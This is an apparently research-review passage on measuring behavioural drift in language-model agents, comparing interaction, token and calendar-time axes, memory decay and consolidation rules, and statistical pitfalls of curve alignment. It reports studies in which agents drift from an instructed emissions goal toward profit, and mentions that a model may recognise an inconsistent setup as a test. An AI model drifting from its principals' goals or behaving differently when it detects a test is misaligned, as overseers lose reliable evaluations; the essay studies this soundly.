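The tested models mostly read sessions that another model had produced. The main session came from Claude Code, so GPT-5 answered probes after thousands of messages in Claude's manner. Ding and colleagues describe the result as a model picking up the manner of another model's transcript, and say that drift over a model's own history remains untested.

In ordinary use, the choice an agent makes at step 10 becomes part of what it reads at step 11. In these experiments, the researchers discarded each answer, so it could not influence later ones, which is a serious limitation for the interaction clock. The 9,643 steps are therefore a series of messages for the tested model to read, with no sequence of its own choices. A flat drift curve under these conditions can't rule out drift that grows through feedback from the model's own actions.

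In the same model, histories from Claude Code sessions also produced about twice as much drift as histories from Codex CLI sessions. The donors and their tasks differed too, so the tool may not be the cause. Still, a laboratory that replays Claude Code sessions to stand in for Codex CLI users could overstate their drift by about a factor of two at every turn count.

### Long histories without repeated actions

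*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated choices in a trading simulation where language models ran an investment fund. The agent's overall goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a target. The researchers then checked whether it returned to the original goal over the next ten time steps. Each time step was one trading quarter and contained several agent steps, because the agent used most of its tools at least once per quarter.

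The paper measures drift in two ways. *Drift through action* compares the portion of the available budget that the tested agent invests in low-emission companies with the portion the same model invests when it has only ever had the emissions goal. If the tested agent invests 60% and the comparison agent 80%, the score is 0.2. *Drift through inaction* measures how many high-emission shares the tested agent fails to sell.

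In three of the four models, drift grew as the profit phase lengthened. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 time steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs. It reached a notable inaction score, 0.72, only when 64 steps were combined with messages urging it to keep pursuing profit.

These results alone can't show whether interactions or tokens matter. The profit phase ranged from 2 to 64 time steps, or from about 3,000 to 91,000 tokens, and each step added between roughly 1,100 and 1,500 tokens. Because tokens rose roughly in proportion to steps, a curve fits one axis about as well as the other. Arike and colleagues therefore changed the history so that the two no longer rose together.

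| History before the return to the original goal | What stayed the same | What happened to drift as the history grew |
|---|---|---|
| One message that repeats a single token | Number of tokens | Much lower than before, with little increase |
| Random strings in place of the agent's messages and tool results | The user's messages | Increased |
| Emptied context | The instructions and the portfolio | No increasing trend |

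The repeated-token results show that a long distance between the instructions and the agent's answer doesn't cause much drift by itself, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose inaction score did not fall in the same way. But a single repeated token is very easy to ignore. Thirty thousand tokens of varied, relevant text might distract a model more, even if none of it contained an example of profit-seeking.

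Arike and colleagues tested whether the agent copies patterns from its context by giving it a history of many user messages, each followed by a random string. Drift increased with the number of these examples, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to drift most here too. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive. The scoring is also a problem, because an agent that copies the random strings can't call its trading tools and gets the maximum drift score even though it isn't pursuing profit.

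When the researchers cleared the context but left the portfolio unchanged, drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase, so the portfolio's growing complexity did not cause the trend. This test used ten runs per condition, half as many as the original.

On balance, the experiment supports counting repeated actions rather than tokens. The best count would include only actions that serve the competing goal and are still in the context. Total agent steps would be a reasonable substitute in this simulation, where the profit steps are all much alike, but not for an agent that does varied tasks. Since the drift seems to depend on what is in the context, a new session should remove it unless the agent's memory has stored the pattern.

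The same number of interactions can also put different amounts of pressure on an agent. In the trading simulation, the profit phase led to more drift when it was followed by news reports and emails arguing for profit. Arike and colleagues did not vary the strength of these messages because they found no simple, objective way to measure it. A laboratory with more insistent simulated users would also struggle to measure the added pressure, and counting turns or tokens would not reveal it.

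In the same study, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own. Sonnet began to drift through action when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of the individual differences were not significant, but they all suggest that drift depends partly on which model wrote the history. Replaying a deployed agent's log to a cheaper laboratory model could therefore understate that model's own drift.

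All four models date from 2024. Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare newer models, because even Claude 3.5 Sonnet did too well on it.

### Levelling off or speeding up

How much the choice of axis matters depends on the shape of the drift curve over a long run. Two papers propose opposite shapes for drift per interaction.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone. Over eight turns, the user made conflicting requests, such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. At each turn t, the researchers calculated the KL divergence D(t) between the model's probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for good behaviour. They then fitted a line to the changes from turn to turn:

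D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

The expected change is zero at the equilibrium, D* = −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.432, so the equilibrium was 20.4. When b is negative, D tends to fall if it is above the equilibrium and rise if it is below.

Reminders of the original instructions lowered the estimate for this model to 17.6. In a second set of conversations, in which models played customers of a shop or an airline, reminders reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%. With reminders, however, the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B on the writing task rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

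The fitted lines are weaker evidence for a stabilising force than they seem. Subtracting the equilibrium from both sides gives

D(t+1) − D* = (1 + b)·(D(t) − D*)

If b is −1, the right-hand side is zero, and the current value says nothing about the next one. Random numbers scattered independently around a fixed average would produce the same slope. The slopes for GPT-4.1 and the larger Llama model lie between −0.96 and −1.25, so simple noise around a constant level could explain them. For the smaller Llama with reminders, b is −2.44. The equation then predicts that each deviation will be 1.44 times as large as the one before, in the opposite direction, which is the reverse of settling down. Eight turns provide only seven changes per conversation, too few to make much of such numbers. (This criticism is an inference from the published coefficients.)

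A model's divergence can be stable even if the model has never drifted. A model that had always written differently from GPT-4.1 would start with a high D and keep it. Measuring drift from the starting point would require comparing the model with its own behaviour at the first turn.

*Agent Drift* reports that the stability of agent teams declines faster as interactions accumulate. It tracks stability with an index that combines 12 measures, including the similarity of answers to equivalent questions and the agents' choice of tools. A value of 1 means perfect stability. The index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first hundred and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. The paper suggests that accumulated drift causes further drift.

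All these interaction counts come from simulation, not deployed agents, and the acceleration may simply follow from how the simulation models agents' behaviour. The median simulated workflow lasted 127 interactions, so more than half ended before interaction 300, and the faster decline also describes a different group of workflows from the slower one.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. At the two published rates, the index would fall by 0.16 over the first 100 interactions and by another 0.38 between interactions 300 and 400, or 0.54 in total. But the fastest-falling group of measures drops by only 46% over 500 interactions, and a weighted average can't fall further than its fastest-falling part. The figures are consistent only if the index recovers between those two periods or if they come from different sets of workflows.

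The two papers don't necessarily contradict each other, because they cover different ranges. *Agent Drift* uses the first 20 interactions as its baseline, and the eight-turn writing task would fit within it. *Agent Drift* also counts exchanges between agents as interactions, whereas Dongre and colleagues count conversational turns. A curve could well stay level for ten turns and bend hundreds of interactions later.

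A mistake in converting between laboratory and deployment interactions has little effect if drift levels off and both agents have reached the plateau, but its effect grows if drift accelerates. Suppose a laboratory overcounts interactions by 10%. At the rates in *Agent Drift*, this shifts the index by 0.016 at interaction 100, which ordinary scatter would hide, and by 0.152 at interaction 400. Two curves that agree over the first hundred interactions could separate later simply because an interaction was slightly smaller in the laboratory.

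## Wall-clock time as the axis

Wall-clock time is the right axis for drift that depends on how much time has passed, regardless of how much the agent has done.

Psychologists have debated a similar idea about human forgetting for almost a century. Edward Thorndike's "law of disuse" held that a memory fades because time passes without its being used. In 1932, John McGeoch objected that time only gives other causes a chance to act. People form new memories that interfere with the old one, and they leave the surroundings that used to bring it to mind. As Altmann and Schunn (2002) recount in *Integrating Decay and Interference*, McGeoch later made the same point about iron, which rusts over time because of chemical reactions, not because time passes.

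McGeoch also explained that the dispute is hard to settle because it is almost impossible to lengthen a period of disuse without also changing the events that fill it. Norris, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of processing load on loss of information from short-term memory*, quote this remark and describe an experiment that tries to separate time from events. People memorised four letters and then named the ink colours of words on a screen for 12 seconds. They recalled about 55% of the letters after 15 easy words and about 38% after 23 easy words. A third group saw 15 hard words, such as GREEN printed in red, and recalled about 34%. The two groups with 15 words had the same number of seconds and events, so neither count explains why the group with hard words forgot more.

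Sleep seems to let time pass without events. *Visual memory*, a review article, describes an experiment by Jenkins and Dallenbach in which students who fell asleep showed no further forgetting, while those who stayed awake kept forgetting. Altmann and Schunn reply that the result counts against decay only if memories decay as fast when people are asleep as when they are awake.

Unlike a sleeping student's memory, an idle agent's stored memory stays the same until a program changes it. But the agent's answers can change after a month in which nothing else happened, because a program can use the date in its calculations, as memory systems that rank entries by age do. Scheduled memory jobs, new versions of the model or its software, and changes in the users and their world also occur as calendar time passes.

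### Memories that lose weight with age

*Generative Agents* (2023) introduced an influential rule of this kind. Its agents, characters in a simulated small town, keep a list of everything they observe. When an agent has to act, a program ranks these memories and puts the highest-ranked ones into the model's context. Part of the ranking is a recency score:

recency = 0.995ʰ

Here h is the number of hours of simulated time since the agent last retrieved the memory. The score halves about every 5.8 days, so it is 0.887 after one day and 0.027 after 30 days.

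Suppose a laboratory replays 30 days of an agent's life in one day, but the program calculates memory age from the real clock. Every memory then looks thirty times younger than it is. By the end, a memory the agent has not used since the start gets a recency score of 0.887 instead of 0.027, so it is barely penalized for its age.

In *Generative Agents* itself, the error would be smaller for some memories. The program adds recency to scores for importance and relevance, after rescaling each so that the lowest value in the list becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The table gives the recency scores before and after rescaling. (These figures are calculated from the published rule, for a list whose memories range from just used to unused for 30 days.)

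| Replayed days since last use | Raw score, clock advanced | Raw score, real clock | Rescaled, clock advanced | Rescaled, real clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.996 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 7 | 0.431 | 0.972 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 0.165 | 0.942 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.027 | 0.887 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

After rescaling, the oldest memory scores 0 either way, and the error is largest for memories of intermediate age. A memory from 15 days ago must score 0.86 higher on importance and relevance combined to outrank one the agent has just used, but only 0.52 higher if the program reads the real clock.

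Other systems use the raw score. LangChain's *Time-weighted vector store retriever*, a documentation page for a search tool, gives this rule:

score = similarity + (1 − decay rate)ʰ

With a decay rate of 0.005, the second term is the same 0.995ʰ, and nothing rescales it. The page also has an example with an extreme decay rate of 0.999, in which the store contains "hello world", last used a day ago, and "hello foo", which is new. A search for "hello world" returns "hello foo", because the exact match is a day old and has lost its whole recency score. The program then sets the date forward by more than five weeks and runs the same search, which now returns "hello world", presumably because both entries are so old that only similarity counts. Nobody added or edited an entry between the searches, so the new date alone seems to have changed the result.

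A laboratory test that ignores age can understate or overstate drift, depending on the probes. If a probe tests recall of something the user mentioned once, weeks earlier, the laboratory agent finds it too easily and appears to forget less than the deployed one. But the laboratory agent makes more mistakes than the deployed one when the probe is about an address that has changed several times, because the old addresses compete too strongly with the current one.

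People show a similar pattern. In 1965, Waugh and Norman gave participants a list of digits at one or four per second, then asked them to name the digit that had followed a given one. The number of digits that came afterwards affected recall far more than the pace did, and Waugh and Norman rejected decay as an explanation for forgetting. When Altmann and Schunn reanalysed the data, they found that pace mattered too. At the slow pace, people remembered late digits better and early digits worse. Altmann and Schunn proposed that the early digits had faded more by the time of the test, which made them harder to recall but also reduced their interference with the late ones.

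Even in an agent with a recency rule, some processes depend on events rather than elapsed time. The agents in *Generative Agents* write *reflections*, which are general conclusions drawn from recent memories, when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150. This happened two or three times a simulated day. A fast replay on the real clock would therefore trigger about the right number of reflections, but the recency scores would be wrong, which would affect the memories that go into each one.

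Retrieving a memory resets its age to zero, so a memory that the agent retrieves once a week never falls below a raw score of 0.431. Elapsed time alone therefore determines a memory's age only if the agent doesn't retrieve it. For other memories, the laboratory must also reproduce when the agent retrieved them. A probe that retrieves a memory can also reset its age, which is another reason to probe a copy.

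The same formula can also use a different unit of time. In Mesa-LLM, a toolkit for simulations with language models, *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* takes its ranking from *Generative Agents* but measures a memory's age in simulation steps. A fast replay with the right number of steps therefore gives that agent the right recency scores, whatever the date. Because the unit can differ, a researcher has to look it up in the code.

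### Memories that expire

Some systems delete old memories. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of how people travel around a city, gives every memory an expiry time that depends on its importance. Memories of events last between 2 hours and 4 days, and reflections between 8 hours and 8 days. Each retrieval extends the expiry time by the memory's original lifespan.

If a laboratory ran this rule on the real clock while replaying 30 days of events in one day, the most trivial event would last 2.5 replayed days instead of 2 hours. An important event that should disappear after 4 days would survive the whole month. The laboratory agent would have a much fuller memory than the deployed agent, even though both had recorded the same events.

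Expiry can also take longer than the whole experiment. conch-core, a small open-source memory package, reduces the strength of stored facts at a rate of 0.02 per day and that of episodes at 0.06 per day, and deletes anything below 0.01. If strength starts at 1 and falls exponentially, a memory that the agent never recalls disappears after

ln(100) / rate

days, which is about 77 days for an episode and 230 for a fact. Laboratory and deployment curves that agree for 30 days therefore provide no test of deletion. The effect of deletion may be modest, since an entry with a strength of 0.01 ranks very low anyway, but until then a search could still return it when nothing else matched.

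A gentler approach is to reorder search results without deleting or hiding any memories. Mem0 describes a feature of its memory product that ranks recently used memories higher and idle ones lower, so that old details compete less with current ones. Altmann and Schunn see a similar need in people. A driver who remembered every earlier speed limit as vividly as the latest would soon be unable to tell which one applied. For an agent with such a feature, the passage of time can improve some answers, so wall-clock drift is not necessarily harmful.

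### Consolidation on a schedule

Many agents clean up their memory at fixed times, as the hypothetical office agent does with its nightly compaction. The write changes the memory, and the schedule only determines when the write happens.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a background process called dreaming that copies selected notes into a long-term memory file. An early version of its documentation, *memory dreaming*, lists four signals for selecting them. How often the agent's searches have recalled a note and how relevant the note was to those searches each count for 35% of the score. The variety of the searches and the note's recency, which has a half-life of 14 days, each count for 15%. A note must also pass a separate threshold for each configured condition.

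Ignoring the date would change this score only moderately. A note last recalled 28 days ago has a recency of 0.25. If a replay ran thirty times as fast and recency were measured on the real clock, the same note would have a recency of about 0.95. Recency counts for 15% of the score, so assuming every signal runs from 0 to 1, the total would rise by about 0.11, enough to promote a borderline note but not an irrelevant one.

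The schedule is probably a bigger problem. OpenClaw runs the whole process as one *cron job*, a task that the computer starts at set times. If the job runs every night, a deployed agent runs it 30 times in a month, while a laboratory agent that replays the month in one real day runs it once, on all 30 days of notes together. Later versions add a signal called "cross-day consolidation", which apparently favours notes that the agent has recalled on several dates. No note could receive it if the whole replay took place on one date.

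If scheduled consolidation causes the drift, researchers can compress time by letting the scheduler read the simulated date or by starting consolidation themselves at the end of each simulated day. Either way, they must wait for it to finish. The number of consolidations is then a better axis than the number of days, because it remains correct when a deployed agent misses a nightly consolidation.

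When sessions happen once a day, wall-clock time is hard to separate from the number of conversations or memory updates. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one of the three groups, the chatbot received a summary of all the earlier conversations, and the researchers regenerated this summary at the end of each day. By the fifth session, four days had passed, with four conversations and four versions of the summary. A change in the chatbot's answers would therefore look the same whether plotted against days, conversations or summary versions.

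The number of hours between sessions was less regular than the number of days. Each session opened at noon and closed at 10 a.m. the next day, so the gap between a participant's consecutive sessions could be anything from about 2 to 46 hours. Comparing participants with short and long gaps, while holding the number of sessions and summaries fixed, might reveal an effect of elapsed time, although participants chose their own gaps.

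### New versions of the model and its software

A provider can replace an agent's model on a particular day, however many sessions the agent has had. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 of every history. In deployment, a replacement 30 days after two users started would reach a user with daily sessions at about session 30 and a user with weekly sessions at session 4 or 5. A plot against sessions would therefore spread one event over many positions.

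Measuring time in days since each agent started can also spread out an abrupt model change. Suppose one agent starts on 1 January 2026 and another on 1 February, and the provider changes the model on 1 March. The jump comes on day 59 for the first agent and day 28 for the second, so averaging many agents by age could make the change look like slow drift. On an axis of calendar dates, both jumps come on 1 March. Memory decay depends on how old the memories are, so it lines up better by agent age than by date. Wall-clock time can therefore mean either the agent's age or the calendar date, and the two differ when agents start on different days.

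The software around the model changes as well. OpenClaw's early version used four signals to rank notes for promotion to long-term memory, and a later version uses more, so the same notes may have a different chance of promotion after an update. Operators who want to compare drift curves need to log the version of every component, including the memory system, and mark each change on the plot.

A laboratory that replays a month in one day will normally use a single model version throughout. To reproduce a model replacement, researchers need both models and must switch between them at the matching point in the history. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, or changed it without telling anyone, researchers cannot repeat this part of the deployment, but they can still compare the stretch before the change with the laboratory curve.

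### Changes in users and their world

Users may change even if the agent doesn't. In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, one group talked to a chatbot that retained nothing between sessions. Repeated exposure affected how competent, useful and close the chatbots seemed to people more than personalisation did. A user who feels closer to an agent may tell it more or rely on it more, which changes the text the agent responds to. In deployment logs, this can look like drift in the agent.

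People's views of a chatbot could change with elapsed time or with the number of conversations. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week for four weeks. The participants' views of it began to converge with their views of their own companions from the third week, which was also the third conversation. Three daily sessions would have had the same effect if only the number of conversations matters, but not if people need weeks to get used to a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues used a daily schedule, but the two studies asked about different things, so comparing their results can't show which explanation is right.

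Mitchell and colleagues also point out that participants in such trials talk to the chatbot at scheduled intervals and know that researchers are recording them, whereas ordinary users talk when they have a reason to. A fixed schedule also removes the bursts and long breaks that would help to separate the effect of elapsed days from the effect of the number of conversations.

The world outside the conversation changes too. An agent may record a supplier's price correctly in January and still quote it in June, after the supplier has raised it twice. Whether this counts as drift depends on the measure. Comparing the agent's answers with its earlier ones shows no change, but checking them against current prices shows a growing error. The best clock for this kind of error is the number of relevant changes in the world. Days are a reasonable substitute if prices change at a steady rate, but a laboratory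 test can include ten price changes in one afternoon.

### What a simulated date can reproduce

Researchers can make a month pass whenever they like if a program reads the time from a clock they control. In *Generative Agents*, one character started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party at 5 p.m. on 14 February. She spent the simulated afternoon of the 13th decorating, and five agents came to the café at the right time the next day. LangChain's tool for setting a false date gives researchers the same kind of control over the date its search uses.

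However, the simulated date has to reach every component that uses the time. OpenClaw also has an optional rule that halves a note's weight in searches every 30 days. *feat(memory): Add opt-in temporal decay for hybrid search scoring* introduced this rule, which calculates a daily note's age from the date in its file name. The rule doesn't reduce the weight of files meant to be permanent, and it calculates the age of other files from when the computer last saved them.

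This could go wrong in a laboratory replay that covers 30 simulated days in one real day (the example is an inference from the rule). The agent's program reads the simulated date, but the computer's file system still uses the real one. A file saved at the end of the run is therefore dated one day after the start, while the program's date is 30 days after the start. The new file looks 29 days old and gets about half its proper weight. The agent's daily notes still get the right weight, because their names contain the simulated date.

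Researchers also need to give the model the date, because information about elapsed time reaches a language model only as text, such as a date in its instructions, a timestamp on a message or a remark by the user. Suppose the memory contains the note "job interview on 3 March". An agent whose instructions give the date as 2 March might offer practice questions, and on 20 March it might ask how the interview went. Without a date, it could go on preparing the user for an interview that has already happened. Models may differ in how much such dates affect their behaviour, so researchers should check their own model before relying on this effect. The dates also have to be consistent. If the instructions give a date in June but a web search returns only pages from March, the agent may act on either date, or the model may recognise the situation as a test.

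| What changes with the calendar | What a simulated date does | What else the laboratory needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recency scores and expiry | Reproduces them | The same date in every component, including files |
| Scheduled consolidation | Starts the jobs at the right point in the history | Enough real time for each job to finish |
| Appointments and deadlines | Makes them approach and pass | A date the model can read, and tools that agree with it |
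| New model or software | Nothing by itself | Both versions and the date of the change |
| Changes in users | Nothing by itself | Recorded sessions, or simulated users who change |
| Changes in the world | Nothing by itself | Dated copies of prices, web pages and other data |

For the first three rows, a researcher can plot the laboratory curve against simulated time and the deployment curve against wall-clock time, so that day 30 means the same on both. For the other three, the usefulness of that axis depends on the material the laboratory supplies for each date. Recorded user messages may not fit the laboratory conversation even if they arrive on the right simulated day, because the users were replying to the deployed agent.

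## How a wrong clock creates false agreement and false disagreement

A plot may not show that its clock is wrong. The wrong clock can make the curves of two agents lie far apart when they drift in the same way, or coincide when they drift for unrelated reasons.

An invented example can show both errors. A laboratory agent makes 100 memory writes a day for 3 days, and its drift after n writes is

D(n) = 1 − exp(−0.01n)

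Each write moves drift about 1% of the remaining distance to its maximum of 1, so drift rises quickly and then levels off. After 300 writes, it is 0.950. A deployed agent that makes 4 writes a day for 75 days also reaches 300 writes.

### False disagreement

Suppose writes cause the drift in both agents, at the same rate per write. The agents then reach each level of drift after the same number of writes, but on very different days.

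| Memory writes | Drift of either agent | Laboratory | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.113 | after about 3 hours | day 3 |
| 100 | 0.632 | day 1 | day 25 |
| 200 | 0.865 | day 2 | day 50 |
| 300 | 0.950 | day 3 | day 75 |

On a wall-clock axis, drift on day 3 is 0.950 for the laboratory agent and 0.113 for the deployed agent. A researcher might conclude that the laboratory result overstates drift more than eightfold. With only three days of deployment data, a researcher might also conclude that the deployed agent is stable, although it is drifting toward 0.950.

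The error is in the horizontal axis, where one laboratory day should count as 25 deployment days. Dividing the laboratory scores by a constant doesn't correct it, because the ratio between the curves falls from about 16 on day 1 to about 8 on day 3.

### False agreement

Now suppose that the deployed agent drifts because its stored facts go out of date, and that its memory writes do no harm at all. Its drift after t days is

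D(t) = 1 − exp(−0.04t)

There are four writes per day, so t = n/4. Substituting this gives 1 − exp(−0.01n), the laboratory formula. The two curves therefore coincide at every point on the write axis, and more checkpoints would only add points that agree. A researcher who chose the axis on which the curves agree would choose memory writes, even though they do not affect the drift in deployment.

The curves match because the deployment rate of 0.04 per day happens to equal the laboratory rate of 0.01 per write times 4 writes per day. With real data the two need not be exactly equal, since any daily rate between 0.035 and 0.045 would keep the curves within 0.05 of each other. That range is still fairly narrow, so a match that nobody arranged is some evidence. It is much weaker evidence if the researchers adjusted the laboratory until the curves agreed, for instance by tightening the word limit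 on summaries, because they would then have picked the drift per write that produces the match.

An operator who trusts the false match may try to slow the drift by saving fewer notes, but the drift will continue at the same pace. A second deployment with a different number of writes per day would expose the error.

### When the count starts in the wrong place

The choice of time scale has changed results in real epidemiological data. In *Time Scales in Epidemiological Analysis*, Chalise, Chicken and McGee (2015) studied the link between blood pressure and death from coronary heart disease in 54 cohorts with 236,624 observations. One model measured time from each person's entry into the study and adjusted for age at entry. Another used age as the time scale without accounting for when each person joined. The two models' estimates of the effect of blood pressure differed significantly in 40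 cohorts. In five cohorts, high blood pressure appeared protective under the age model, though the effect was not statistically significant.

Most of the disagreement disappeared in a model that also used age but counted people only from the age at which they joined. Its estimates differed significantly from the time-in-study model's in only 3 cohorts. Both scales are measured in years, so the disagreement came mainly from ignoring when each person's record began.

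Records of deployed agents can also begin late. Suppose researchers first probe the deployed agent on day 25, after 100 writes, and treat that day as the start. If it follows the write law, its drift rises by 0.950 − 0.632 = 0.318 over the next 200 writes. The laboratory agent's drift rises by 0.865 over its first 200. Writes are the right clock, and both agents follow the same law, but the deployment curve is only 37% as high. For a fair comparison, the researchers have to measure the laboratory agent's drift from its hundredth write too.

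### Percentage of the run

In the original example, we can compare a 3-day run with a 75-day run by plotting both from 0% to 100% complete. Halfway through, each agent has made 150 writes, so both are at 0.777 if writes cause the drift.

It works only because both agents write at a steady pace. Suppose the deployed agent makes 200 writes in its first 15 days, while its user is setting it up, and 100 in the remaining 60 days.

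| Share of days elapsed | Laboratory writes | Laboratory drift | Deployment writes | Deployment drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 0.451 | 200 | 0.865 |
| 50% | 150 | 0.777 | 238 | 0.907 |
| 80% | 240 | 0.909 | 275 | 0.936 |
| 100% | 300 | 0.950 | 300 | 0.950 |

When drift is plotted against days, the deployed agent seems to drift much faster at first than the laboratory agent, although each write has the same effect on both. Plotting drift against the percentage of writes completed would remove this disagreement.

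Any percentage axis also depends on when the run stops. If a deployed agent drifts twice as fast per write but its run ends after 150 writes, half as many as the laboratory run, the two curves coincide at every percentage and the plot hides the twofold difference. The percentage is also unknown until the run ends. Day 37.5 is the 50% point of a 75-day deployment, but it becomes the 25% point if the operator keeps the agent for another 75 days. The axis therefore cannot be used to predict how much an agent will have drifted by a given day.

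In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured drift against the percentage of each conversation completed. Their voice assistant, ARC, led 80 older adults through sessions on health and well-being over three days. They use "drift" for a turn in which the assistant departs from the session's protocol, not for a lasting change in the agent. They divided each session into tenths and calculated the share of the assistant's turns that had drifted in each. In sessions on physical wellness, this share rose from 3% in the first tenth to 38% in the seventh.

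The percentage axis is useful here because it lets the researchers combine short and long conversations that follow the same structure. Physical wellness sessions were meant to move from goals to reflection and then to an action plan. If ARC tends to go wrong while making the action plan, percentages may align those problems across sessions better than turn numbers would.

But the axis doesn't show how many turns it took to reach the peak. These sessions averaged 20 turns, with a standard deviation of 7.3, and about half the turns were ARC's. By the paper's definition of position, the tenth with the most drift contains the assistant's 7th turn in a session where it takes 10, and its 13th and 14th in a session where it takes 20. A session with eight assistant turns has none in that tenth, so it contributes nothing to the peak. The curve therefore can't show whether drift depends on the stage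 of the plan or on the number of turns so far.

The timing is also uncertain. Viranda and colleagues did not formally test it, and a language model applied the drift labels. On 36 sessions, the drift rates from its labels agreed only weakly with those from human labels (a coefficient of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Any two rising curves can be made to match

A percentage axis stretches a whole run by one factor. *Time warping* can stretch some parts of a curve and shrink others until the curve fits another one. This always works for curves that only rise.

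Let f(n) be the laboratory curve for n from 0 to N, and g(t) the deployment curve for t from 0 to T. Suppose both are continuous and strictly increasing, with f(0) = g(0) and f(N) = g(T).

Since f is continuous and strictly increasing, it takes every value between f(0) and f(N) exactly once. It therefore has an inverse, f⁻¹, which is also continuous and strictly increasing. Define

h(t) = f⁻¹(g(t))

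Every value of g lies between f(0) and f(N), so h(t) exists for every t. It runs from h(0) = 0 to h(T) = N and is continuous and strictly increasing, so it is a valid warp. Applying f to both sides gives

f(h(t)) = g(t)

for every t, which means that the warped laboratory curve equals the deployment curve everywhere. ∎

The warp matches each moment of the deployment to the moment when the laboratory agent had drifted equally far, and treats the two as the same point in time.

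Suppose the deployed agent makes 4 writes a day and its drift rises in a straight line to 0.950 over 75 days, a clearly different pattern from the laboratory's. On day 37.5 its drift is 0.475, a level the laboratory agent reached after 64 writes. The warp therefore fits the two curves perfectly by assigning 64 writes to the first half of the deployment and 236 to the second. This time axis is wrong, because the agent actually made 150 writes in each half.

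Even if the final levels differ, a researcher can cut off the higher curve where it passes the lower curve's maximum and align the rest. A match after free warping is therefore not evidence that the laboratory reproduced the course of the drift.

### What curve registration can identify

Statisticians call this kind of alignment *curve registration*. They developed it for data such as girls' growth curves, where the growth spurt comes at different ages and researchers have to line the spurts up before comparing them. *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation* (Marron, Ramsay and colleagues, 2015) describes two kinds of time in such data. Clock time is calendar time, and system time is a scale on which all girls reach puberty at the same age.

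They stress that whether something counts as a difference in timing depends on what is known about its cause. Acidity is known to shift the peaks in chemical spectra of wine sideways, so aligning the peaks makes sense. In temperature records from Montreal, it is less clear whether spring came late or the whole year was cold.

Their simplest example is a set of parallel straight lines. Suppose two agents both drift by 0.01 a day, and one is always 0.10 above the other. The higher agent may be ten days ahead on the same path, or it may have had an extra 0.10 of drift from the start. Both descriptions fit perfectly, so we can't tell from the curves alone which is right.

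Chakraborty and Panaretos (2017), in *Functional Registration and Local Variations*, prove that a collection of curves determines its warps if two conditions hold. The first is that the unwarped curves all have the same shape, without flat stretches, and differ only in height. The second is that the warps neither speed time up nor slow it down on average.

Without the assumption of a single shape, the answer is no longer unique. In one of their counterexamples, translated into drift, every agent's drift would rise in a straight line on the right clock, but half the agents have a clock that makes them drift early and the other half have one that makes them drift late. Midway through, the early group has reached 56% of its final drift and the late group 44%. The same data would arise if all the agents shared one clock and drifted along two differently shaped curves. Data from more agents of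 the same kind would not show which explanation is right. In other counterexamples, the answer is still not unique when the warps have to be smooth or when the researcher knows where the unwarped curves peak.

In practice, as *Registration for Incomplete Non-Gaussian Functional Data* (2021) explains, researchers obtain a single answer by adding assumptions, such as limits on how complicated a warp may be. The answer they get therefore depends on the assumptions they add.

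The condition on average speed is an even bigger obstacle to comparing laboratory and deployment, because a laboratory that fits 75 days into 3 days speeds time up on purpose. Chakraborty and Panaretos point out that their condition amounts to knowing the true time scale, and that a known overall change of speed can be undone. To undo it for drift curves, a researcher would already need to know the exchange rate between laboratory and deployment time, which is what they hope to learn from the fit.

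### Reversals and plateaus

A curve that goes down as well as up is harder to fit by warping the time axis. Warping changes when the curve reaches each level, but not the levels themselves or their order. It therefore doesn't change the curve's *total variation*, the total distance it travels up and down.

Suppose a deployed agent's drift rises from 0 to 0.6, falls to 0.4 after its user corrects it, and then rises to 0.9. Its total variation is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.3. A laboratory agent whose drift climbs straight from 0 to 0.9 has a total variation of 0.9, so no warp of the time axis can align the two curves. Curves with equal totals can also fail to align. A laboratory curve that rises from 0 to 0.7, falls to 0.5 and ends at 0.9 also has a total variation of 1.3, but no warp can turn its peak of 0.7 into a peak of 0.6.

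If the peaks and troughs match in height and order, the agreement is informative even after warping. The rises and falls between them have to be larger than the scatter between repeated measurements, because noise also produces small ups and downs.

Researchers also have to check the curves' heights, not just the average distance between the curves after alignment. Marron and colleagues took two bell-shaped curves that differed only in height, so there was no timing to correct. An unrestricted warp still cut the distance between them from 0.500 to 0.024 by distorting one peak into a narrow spike. *Sobolev-Regularized Objective Functions for Robust Pairwise Alignment of Functional Data* (2026) gives an example with two triangular waves, one twice as tall as the other. The fitted warp held the shorter wave at its peak for the middle half of the run.

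Plateaus constrain the fit less. Suppose the deployed agent's drift stays at 0.5 for 20 days, while the laboratory agent's drift passes through 0.5 without pausing. A strictly increasing warp can compress those 20 days into a second but can't eliminate them, so an exact match is impossible, though the mismatch would be too small to notice in measured data. Some versions of *dynamic time warping*, an alignment algorithm first developed for speech, remove this constraint by letting one clock stop for several steps while the other advances.

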